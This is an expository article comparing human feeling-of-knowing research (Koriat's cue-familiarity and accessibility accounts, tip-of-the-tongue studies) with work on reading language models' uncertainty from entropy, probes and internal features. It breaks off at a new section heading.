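The students' own feelings of knowing predicted their results better than other people's feelings did, so the students drew on something personal. But a table of how hard each question is for people in general could have predicted the results better than the students did. The table's advantage was clear on multiple-choice tests, though not when students relearned the answers or read them in brief flashes. Inconsistent judgments don't explain this advantage, because students who compared the same two questions again made the same choice 83% of the time, and most of the reversals involved questions they had ranked as equal or nearly equal.

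### Does the feeling come from memory itself?

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to looking up a file's name in a computer's directory without opening the file. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned, and it would explain why the feeling of knowing is usually right. But it should also keep working when the search goes wrong, so a person who can think only of wrong names should still sense whether the right one is in memory.

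One rival account is that people judge by how familiar the question seems. *Why Students Think They Understand*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, describes an experiment that Lynne Reder published in 1987. People did a short task with pairs of words such as "golf" and "par", and later quickly decided whether they could answer questions that included some of those words. One question was what golfers call a score of one under par on a hole (a birdie). Seeing the words beforehand made people more likely to think they knew the answer, but no more likely to know it.

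Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, review further evidence for this account. Schwartz and Metcalfe found in 1992 that, after people failed to recall an answer, earlier exposure to words from the question strengthened their feeling of knowing, while earlier exposure to the answer generally did not. If people directly monitored whether the answer was in memory, the pattern should have been reversed. Reder and Ritter found a similar effect in arithmetic: after working on 25 + 39, people were more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen.

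According to Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing comes from the search for the answer. A failed search still brings things to mind, such as a possible first letter, a related name or a memory of where one heard the word. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling, whether or not any of it is correct. In one of his 1993 experiments, people studied meaningless strings of letters, recalled as many letters as they could, and judged whether they would recognise the whole string. Both right and wrong letters strengthened the feeling. The feeling predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.55, but the number of letters recalled, right or wrong, predicted it just as well (0.58).

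On this account, the feeling is usually accurate only because most of what comes to mind is correct. It should therefore be inaccurate for questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind.

### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this prediction with 36 students and 95 questions, many chosen to be deceptive. The students wrote down an answer if they had one, estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, and later took the four-option test. When asked to name the first Roman emperor, 14 students wrote an answer, and none wrote the correct one, Augustus. Only six students answered the question about Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six correctly wrote Zimmerman.

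Koriat then looked at students who had given no answer to a question. Their feeling of knowing predicted recognition well on questions that other students mostly got right (gamma = 0.50), but not on "deceptive" questions, which other students mostly got wrong (gamma = −0.05). When they had a strong feeling of knowing about a deceptive question, they put their chances of choosing the right option at 92% on average, but chose it only 36% of the time.

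In a second experiment, 30 new students had five seconds to judge whether they could pick the right answer from two options. Koriat matched the deceptive questions with ordinary ones that had drawn about as many answers in the first experiment, and added questions that hardly anyone tries to answer. Leaving out the few cases in which students thought of an answer within five seconds, the results were:

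| Type of question | Estimated chance of being right | Actually right | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers usually right | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Answers usually wrong | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few people answer | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students' feelings of knowing were almost equally strong for the first two types of question, though they did far better on the first. For the last two, their test scores were similar but their feelings of knowing were very different. In both comparisons, the feeling varied with the number of answers a question tends to produce rather than whether students could recognise the right one. On the deceptive questions, a stronger feeling went with a slightly lower chance of being right.

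One result from the first experiment fits direct access better. Students who wrote a right answer estimated their chances at 95% on average, and those who wrote a wrong one at 84%, so they had some sense of which answers were right. Koriat suggests that right answers come to mind more easily and that students noticed this. He had found earlier that correct information comes to mind faster, but he did not measure speed in this experiment.

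A defender of direct access could also say that the monitor worked properly on the deceptive questions because it detected an answer in memory, even though that answer was wrong. But a monitor that can't distinguish Augustus from another emperor would be of little help in judging whether you know who the first emperor was. In practice, a defender who makes this argument concedes most of what Koriat claims.

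### Familiarity first, then the search

Koriat and Levy-Sadot argue that first familiarity and then accessibility contribute to the feeling of knowing. People asked about something unfamiliar quickly answer "don't know", with little or no search. If the subject is familiar, they search their memory, and whatever comes to mind strengthens the feeling.

One example is a pair of questions that Israeli students were asked about where American universities are. When one group was asked which state Yale is in, 42% answered, naming nine different states, all of them wrong (Yale is in Connecticut). Those who gave no answer estimated their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% did. When another group was asked about the College of William and Mary, nobody answered, and the students correctly felt that they didn't know. Both groups knew the same states, but only the familiar university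 prompted students to search through them for an answer.

To separate the two influences, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. In one set, they asked who composed and who choreographed each of two ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Legend of Joseph*. *Swan Lake* is much more familiar, and most people can name more composers than choreographers. Forty students answered questions of each kind and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options.

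The estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They were also higher when the answer came from a large category, such as composers (45%), than from a small one (38%). People reasoning about their chances would be expected to give lower estimates for large categories, which contain more possible wrong answers. As predicted, category size affected the estimates more when the subject was familiar. These differences did not reflect what the students knew, because they chose the right option only 28% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

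The evidence for the order of the two steps is weaker. In another experiment, students could earn or lose points on each question and had to decide beforehand whether it should count. Some decided right after reading the question, and others waited ten seconds. If the search starts only after familiarity has had its effect, the size of the category should barely affect immediate decisions. But students who decided immediately chose to count 48% of questions with large categories and 35% of those with small ones. The difference was smaller but still present in another group, which took an average of 1.7 seconds to decide. Koriat and Levy-Sadot now suggest that some clues come to mind automatically while people read the question. That is plausible, but it makes the two steps harder to distinguish.

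### Confidence follows the majority

The same problem affects confidence in an answer already given. Koriat first noticed it in 1975, when he asked people to match foreign words with English meanings, such as deciding which of "chou" and "mei" means "beautiful" and which means "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, even though they had never heard of some of the languages. They even seemed to know when they were right, because their accuracy rose from 54% for wild guesses to 66% for their most confident choices. They had never learned the words, so they can't have been relying on a memory of them.

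Koriat solved the puzzle by adding word pairs that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their confidence depended on whatever made an answer appealing to most people, and in the first study that answer was usually right.

Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in One’s Answers* (2008) extends this to general knowledge. 41 students answered 105 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. After a short break, they answered all the questions again. Koriat sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students had chosen the same answer, which is more agreement than chance would normally produce.

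| What most students chose | Number of questions | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 35 | 80% | 67% | 0.47 |
| The wrong answer | 13 | 66% | 70% | −0.24 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 65% | 64% | 0.04 |

Students who were right were more confident than those who were wrong on questions that most students answered correctly, but less confident on questions that most answered incorrectly. Even the better-scoring half of the students showed this pattern.

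Gamma was 0.24 across all the questions, but we can infer little from this about everyday life because Koriat deliberately looked for misleading questions. With fewer of them, gamma would have been higher. The drop below zero is also based on only 13 questions, though Koriat found the same reversal in his word-matching study and in the 1995 study of unrecalled answers.

Speed may explain part of the pattern. Students chose the majority answer faster, whether it was right or wrong, and they were more confident in answers they reached quickly. A fast answer is more likely to be right on most questions but more likely to be wrong on deceptive ones, and students had no way to tell the two kinds apart.

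### Confidence as repeated sampling

Consistency is another possible clue. To answer a question, people may think of several considerations and see which option most of them favour. The more the considerations agree, the more confident they feel. Koriat later developed this idea into the self-consistency model, which treats each consideration as a random draw from a pool that people largely share.

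Suppose each person draws three considerations from a pool in which 70% support the right answer. They choose the answer that most of the three support, and their confidence is the share of the three that support it.

| Considerations for the right answer | How often this happens | Choice | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | right | 100% |
| 2 | 44.1% | right | 67% |
| 1 | 18.9% | wrong | 67% |
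| 0 | 2.7% | wrong | 100% |

About 78% of people choose the right answer, with an average confidence of 81%. The other 22% choose the wrong one, with an average confidence of 71%. People who are right are therefore more confident on average, even though nobody has checked whether any consideration is true. If only 30% of the pool favours the right answer, about 78% choose the wrong answer, with an average confidence of 81%, and the 22% who are right have an average confidence of 71%.

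The second answers in the 2008 experiment partly support this model. Students repeated the majority's answer 86% of the time and the minority's answer 77% of the time. They had also initially been more confident in answers they later repeated (73%) than in those they changed (56%). Researchers similarly estimate a language model's confidence by having it answer the same question many times.

The simple version of the model is incomplete, however. If everyone drew a new sample from the same pool each time, a person who chose the minority answer in the example would choose it again only 22% of the time, far below the 77% that Koriat observed. People differ in what they know, and students may also have remembered their answers from a few minutes earlier.

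### Tip-of-the-tongue states with no word to find

If people infer the feeling from clues, they should sometimes have it when there is nothing to recall, such as when they are asked to name Mercury's moon (Mercury has none). In 1998, Schwartz found that people report tip-of-the-tongue states for questions that have no answer. In 2000, Schwartz and colleagues found that these illusory states are weaker than those for real words. Hart's monitor could not have detected a word that doesn't exist, so at least some tip-of-the-tongue states must come from something else. Because the states for real words are stronger, the word itself may also contribute, perhaps by bringing more clues to mind.

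Extra information can also make people feel that they know a word without making it easier to recall. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) found that definitions with redundant information tended to exaggerate people's feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Smith (1997) taught people about imaginary animals, then asked for their names. People who had also seen pictures of the animals had more tip-of-the-tongue states, but learning about the animals' diet and size made no such difference, so the amount of information can't be all that matters.

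Huebert and colleagues found in 2023 that the details people offer in this state are often no more accurate than chance. This appears to conflict with Roger Brown and McNeill's experiment, in which 57% of the first letters students guessed were correct. But that figure leaves out the students who neither accepted the experimenters' word nor found another. Those students were the least likely to have had a real word in mind, so the overall rate may well have been lower. The result is compatible with some real partial recall, but it can't show how often a first letter that comes to mind is right.

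On Koriat's account, recalling a wrong first letter can help create the feeling that the word is in memory. On the transmission deficit account, the feeling can come from selecting the right word and failing only to find its sounds. Both could be true of different cases, and a person who is stuck may not be able to tell which one applies.

### "I don't know" and "I don't remember"

When people can't recall an answer, they may say "I don't remember", which implies that they once knew it, or "I don't know", which doesn't. *I don’t remember vs. I don’t know* treats the two replies as reports of different experiences. If people make this distinction accurately, they should later recognise more of the answers they said they didn't remember than of those they said they didn't know.

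Some indirect evidence suggests that people can distinguish between facts they can't recall and facts they don't know. In James and Burke's experiment, reading words that sounded similar to the answer helped people recall it if they had reported a tip-of-the-tongue state, but not if they had said "don't know". But people also rely on clues, such as how familiar a question seems, when they judge that they don't know. In studies cited by Koriat and Levy-Sadot, when researchers made questions more familiar to people who could not answer them, those people took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed, wrongly, that they knew.

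People who feel that they don't know an answer may still have it in memory. In Koriat's 1995 study, students who had no answer and only a weak feeling of knowing still chose the right one of four options 43.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The figure was 64.1% when the feeling was strong. Some of the students who chose correctly despite a weak feeling may have ruled out the wrong options, but others probably had the answer in memory.

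These errors matter because people use the feeling of knowing to decide how long to keep trying. Nelson and colleagues found in 1984 that when students came up with no answer, they had searched longer if the feeling was strong. This is sensible for most questions, since the feeling is right more often than not. On deceptive questions, however, it encourages people to keep searching when they are least likely to succeed, and a long, unsuccessful search can make them more likely to get stuck on the same word again. The woman who can't name the actor has good reason to think she knows his name, but his face and the titles of two other films would make her feel that way even if she had never learned it, so trying to pick his name from her friend's list of four is a better test.

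## Can a model's uncertainty be read from its internal signals?

Psychologists can't observe a person's memory directly, so they rely on what people report and later recognise. Researchers can, however, record every number a language model computes while it processes a question. Some of those numbers help predict whether the answer will be wrong, but it is harder to show that they reflect what the model has learned about the fact rather than how familiar the names in the question are.

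### Entropy, agreement and probes

The cheapest signal is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which Sok and colleagues found predicts errors fairly well at the first token of an answer. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose a model is asked for the botanist's birthplace and gives one town a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each. The entropy is about 0.57 bits. If it gives four towns 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits.

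Entropy also rises when a model is uncertain only about wording, for example between "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon". Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by measuring entropy over meanings instead of wordings. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the researchers calculate the uncertainty from the groups.

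Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving "Lyon" four times, "the city of Lyon" three times, "Lyon, France" once and "Dijon" twice. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives Lyon a probability of 0.8 and Dijon 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. A simpler measure of agreement is the share of the most common answer, here 80%. Both measures need many answers to each question, which is slow and takes a lot of computation.

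Entropy and agreement measure how widely a model's answers are spread, so a model that gives the same wrong town every time will look certain. A probe might catch such an error, because it learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They then averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The line from one average to the other is the probe's direction, *w* = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question with hidden state *h* gets the score

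score = (*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where μ is the midpoint between the averages and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If μ₁ is (4, 3) and μ₀ is (1, −1), then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with hidden state (3.5, 3) is (1, 2) away from the midpoint and scores (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2, so the probe predicts a right answer. One at (2, −1) scores −1.9, which predicts a wrong one.

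### Predicting errors before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using only questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia. They then tested the probes on questions of other kinds. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained a classifier that worked only from the text of the question, as represented by a separate OpenAI model. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

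| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

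On TriviaQA, the classifier that had no access to hidden states, and so no information about what the model had stored, beat the probe for five of the six models. If half the questions ask for countries, of which a model gets 90% right, and half ask for years, of which it gets 30% right, a classifier that can only tell countries from years would have an AUROC of 0.81. A good score on a mixed set of trivia is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything about individual facts.

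The results on new kinds of question are more impressive. The probes beat both alternatives for all six models on birth years and cities. Every question there has the same form, so the shortcut just described is unavailable. The probes learned something from TriviaQA that carried over to these questions, but much of what the text classifier learned did not.

However, none of the three methods did much better than chance on word problems, which require several steps of reasoning. The choice of training questions also mattered. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the narrower sets instead, only some transferred well, and the probes' directions were mostly at right angles to one another. The researchers suggest that some of these probes had picked up cues specific to one set of questions.

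Srey and colleagues probed at a later stage, after the model had reasoned about whether a statement was true. They trained the probe on the model's own confidence in its verdicts, so they needed no labels from people. The probe classified 90% of simple true or false statements correctly, compared with 85% when they just asked the model. Its accuracy was about 70% on two harder collections. The probes again transferred unevenly. One trained on statements about animals did nearly as well on cities as one trained on cities (92% and 94%). But the probe trained on cities was right only 57% of the time about text that another model had written, compared with 68% for a probe trained on such text.

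The extreme scores in the birth-year test are consistent with the question-only probe measuring the model's confidence, but also with it measuring how famous the person is. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the right answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One high-scoring wrong answer put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. For some of the lowest-scoring questions, the model replied that it didn't know.

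### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked more directly for an internal signal of an entity's fame, or of something like it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. These directions are called features, and many are active only when the text has some recognisable property.

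"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested two small Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some of the models' internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, the main known-entity feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and the main unknown-entity feature on "20 Angry Men". The same two features distinguished "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine" and Michael Jordan from "Michael Joordan". The unknown-entity features were also more often active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

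Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by changing them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 test questions. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's parameters, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The features also changed how much later layers attended to the entity's name, which is how the model retrieves facts about the entity. The changes were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do in ordinary use.

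Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in the chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a study published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the chatbot, but a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress this group. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and gives no sport when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. It named a seemingly random sport for Batkin (chess, on one occasion) when the researchers switched on the "known answer" features.

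Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In the same work, the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, the model could not recall any of his papers, but his name was familiar enough that it guessed instead of declining.

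A name feature is only a rough guide to a model's uncertainty about a particular fact, because language models process text from left to right. In the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the hidden state at the end of the title can't depend on the words that follow, so the feature would have the same value if the prompt asked for the sound engineer instead of the director.

### Knowledge or familiarity?

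If models encode how often a name appeared in their training data, a probe could use that information to predict errors without detecting anything about the fact in question. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that training frequency can be estimated from a model's internals, although this takes more than reading one hidden state.

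Merullo and colleagues studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. A model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" through many layers of complicated calculation, but for some relations a single linear formula gives nearly the same result for every name. The researchers tested how well such a formula worked by using it to edit the model's hidden state for a name, then checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. In OLMo models, success correlated at 0.82 with how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in the training text.

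They then did the reverse, using the quality of the formula to predict the counts. For relations they had held back, they estimated how often the answer (such as "trumpet") occurred in the training text to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Predictions from the model's accuracy and output probabilities did about 30 percentage points worse. The method also worked to some extent on a different model trained on different text, with 65% of estimates within a factor of ten. Some estimates were far off. For "Princess Diana", the true count was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when they started from Prince William and 131 when they started from Prince Harry.

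They were much less successful at predicting how often the subject and the answer appear together, barely improving on always guessing the average. Most of these counts were close to the average, which left little room for improvement. The weak predictions are still a problem for inferring what a model knows from frequency, because Gottesman and colleagues found that joint mentions are the best predictor of whether a model gets a fact right.

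A fair test of a probe compares it with simple clues, and some probes do poorly in that comparison. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines models that write conclusions from a set of premises. Before the model answered, a predictor using only four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe on new kinds of problem. After the model answered, ten visible properties of the answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of at least 0.947 in one model, compared with at most 0.837 for the probe. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text without a probe.

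The same work shows that careless marking can produce a false signal. When the researchers marked answers by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct and the probe did about as well as the visible properties. When two strong models judged the answers instead, only 5.5% were correct and the probe did much worse than those properties. These tests measured reasoning rather than recall, but the same checks are possible for factual questions.

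Comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects would be even more informative. Moreno Cencerrado, Ferrando and their colleagues did not do this, though it would be easy for the birth-year questions, where visits to each person's Wikipedia page could measure popularity.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the name, its popularity and the question's difficulty are identical. Across questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning, before it had stated any answer, added little to predictions based on question difficulty and other simple clues. But they could still distinguish between two attempts at the same question. So hidden states can carry information that popularity does not explain. However, the model has already begun to reason by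 that point, and the signal may reflect how well one attempt is going rather than whether the fact is stored. A probe that uses only the question can't separate the two attempts because it gives both the same score.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, which have no fame outside the experiment, and then trained the models on ordinary trivia to judge whether they knew an answer. The models also got better at judging whether they knew the invented facts, although they had never practised on those. This rules out general fame as the clue the models used, but not familiarity, since learning a fact about an invented person also makes the name familiar.

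### Teaching facts without teaching judgment

A model can also judge itself in words. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies:

*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, *J* is 0.75. Fu and colleagues call this score a feeling of knowing in a purely functional sense, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

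They first asked where in the network the judgment forms. They scrambled the hidden states for the subject's name, which disrupted the yes-or-no reply, then restored the original states one layer at a time to see which layers brought the reply back. In Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 across six wordings of the request, though they tested this on only 40 questions. Meng and colleagues had earlier used the same method on other models and placed factual recall about one-third of the way through.

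Fu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that judging is a separate step that follows recall. However, the comparison is across different models and prompts. The model also has to form its answer to any yes-or-no question at the end of the prompt, which may itself favour late layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes already worked well from around the middle of the network. Both results could hold if the information is available by the middle and the model turns it into a "yes" or "no" later.

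A separate judgment could fall out of step with what the model knows. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts in the ordinary way and measured how well *J* separated right answers from wrong ones before and after:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
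| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly, but AUROC fell in six of them. The two smallest started close to chance, so their AUROC had little room to fall, and only the 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its ability to judge. The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size, which depends heavily on the details of training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell by 0.04 here but by 0.14 and 0.17 in two other set-ups. AUROC also fell slightly when Fu and colleagues inserted 200 facts by editing the parameters directly instead of training.

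The 3-billion-parameter model more often replied that it could not answer questions it would have got right, while the 32-billion-parameter model more often replied that it could answer questions it got wrong. Instructing both models to be more cautious would therefore help the larger one but harm the smaller one.

### Keeping the judgment up to date

The researchers' remedy has three stages. In the first, the model answers questions in its own words. The researchers correct only the wrong answer within each reply and train the model on that part alone, saving copies of the model as they go. This disturbs the rest of the model less than training on a standard list of questions and answers. In the second stage, they train a set of added parameters to predict whether each saved copy can answer a given question. The correct prediction for the same question may be "no" for an early copy and "yes"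 for a later one, so memorising one prediction per question doesn't work. In the third stage, they reward the model for a correct prediction followed by either a right answer or a sensible explanation of why it can't give one.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 trivia questions that were not part of the training:

| State of the model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
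| Before any new facts | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| Ordinary training on new facts | 54.6% | 0.519 |
| First stage | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| First two stages | 69.9% | 0.770 |
| All three stages | 69.2% | 0.809 |

The small gain in accuracy may be due to chance, since accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 69.9% across repeated runs of the first two stages, but AUROC improved in every repetition. The finished model still classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as answerable, down from 68% at the start. An existing method, EliCal, reached almost the same AUROC (0.810) on the original model with some loss of accuracy, so the new method's main advantage is for models that keep learning. When Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in turn, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 if they trained the judgment only after the first batch, but stayed at about 0.80 if they retrained it after each one.

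### When the wrong answers agree

Fu and colleagues then examined what the trained judgment depends on. They had the model answer 5,000 trivia questions 16 times each and selected the 1,149 it got wrong every time. For each of these, they calculated the share of attempts that gave the most common wrong answer.

| Share giving the same wrong answer | Questions | Average *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 840 | 0.413 |
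| 20–40% | 178 | 0.486 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.571 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.591 |
| 80–100% | 31 | 0.808 |

The judgment nearly doubles as the wrong answers agree more closely, whereas it would be equally low in every row if it tracked correctness. Agreement is a reasonable clue in general, because a model that has stored a fact will usually repeat it, but here it was misleading every time. The correlation across individual questions is modest (0.24), and the last row is based on 31 questions. The marking may have been too strict on some of those, rejecting acceptable answers.

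The judgment was also easy to manipulate. On 1,460 questions with nothing added, the average *J* was 0.60 and the model answered 41% correctly. Putting a few unrelated words before the question cut *J* to 0.18, though accuracy rose slightly. Putting false but related sentences before it raised *J* to 0.77, while accuracy fell to 40%. True, related sentences raised *J* only to 0.68, but accuracy rose to 51%.

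These results resemble Koriat's. He found that people felt surer they knew an answer when more information came to mind, whether or not it was correct, and were more confident in answers that most people gave. But Fu and colleagues ran these tests only on a model they had already trained to judge itself. The model's dependence on agreement and context may have come from that training or existed before it.

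The model judged its own success more accurately after reasoning through the problem. On 440 mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.60 when it judged from the question alone and 0.91 when it judged after writing a full solution. However, with the solution in view, the model can assess its written work, which is a different task from predicting whether it will succeed.

### Does a human-like failure leave a readable trace?

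Two models could make identical errors but differ internally, so even if models failed in exactly the same way as people, their uncertainty might not be readable from their hidden states. In one model, an unfamiliar name might activate a feature that marks the answer as a guess, which a probe could detect. A probe would fail on the other if its calculation for a guess looked just like its calculation for a stored fact.

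People's feeling of knowing is only a rough guide to what they can recognise. If the analogy with language models holds at all, a model's internal signals should be a weak guide to what it knows, and should follow familiarity and agreement.

Two older models in the experiments by Fu and colleagues show that a model can learn facts without learning to judge its own knowledge. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 answered 64% and 70% of questions about the new facts correctly, but their judgments stayed at an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even after training aimed at the judgment itself. This score suggests that the models gave practically the same judgment for every question. A probe might still have found a signal in their hidden states, but nobody could have inferred one from those judgments.

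The direct evidence that a model's uncertainty can be read from its internal signals is good but limited. In open models with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on hidden states predicts whether a short factual answer will be right, even for kinds of question it was not trained on. It is unknown how well the probe would predict this if popularity were held fixed.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on right and wrong answers, but a wrong answer may come from a missing fact or from a failure to recall a stored one. This training doesn't teach a probe to separate the two, so a user can't tell from a low score for the botanist whether to reword the question or give up. Calderon and colleagues' tests could supply better labels. Researchers could take facts that one of the open Gemma 3 models got wrong, sort them by whether the model could complete the original Wikipedia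 passage, and train a probe on that difference. If the probe worked on new topics, its score would be much closer to a feeling of knowing than any of the signals described so far.

### Readable from outside, unused inside

A probe is a separate program, so its success doesn't mean that the model uses the same information. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. Whatever the probe detected had no effect on the percentages the model gave. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap in answers. Probes trained to find the right option chose it more often than the models did, in both model families tested and on every set of questions.

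To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this and found that the unknown-entity feature affects whether the model declines to answer. But among questions that a small Gemma chat model did answer, they found another feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases such as a cause that "remains under investigation". The model still gave many wrong answers when this feature was more active beforehand.

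Internal signals can also err in the other direction, indicating ignorance when the model can answer. Another analysis in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model that is asked about a square root while playing a preschool child. The role strengthens an "I don't know" feature, although the model can answer the question outside the role. A probe built on that feature would wrongly indicate that the model lacked the answer.

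Leading commercial models report only moderately well whether they know an answer. Park and colleagues asked three of them trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results most often, 91% of the time, but only because it got 93% of the questions right and answered "yes" to almost everything. The published rates imply that it answered "yes" for about 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 77% for GPT-5.2 and about 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

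A model may not act on its own confidence ratings, even when they are informative. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their chances of success before and after attempting a problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low.

Cao and colleagues then wrote a program that collects Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings and has the model try a problem again when the ratings predict failure. Across 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them gave only 53.7%. However, Cao and colleagues hid the ratings from the step that chose among several attempts at the same problem. The ratings helped to show which problems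 the model was likely to fail, but they differed little between attempts at the same problem and did not reliably identify the best one.

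## Why do models make confident errors about well-known subjects?

Models tend to get more facts right about subjects that appear more often in their training text. But they still make mistakes about famous people, and probes and confidence scores often miss these mistakes. Frequency seems to be part of the cause, because a model that has learned a lot about someone has also learned links that can lead to a wrong answer.

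### Errors that draw on real knowledge

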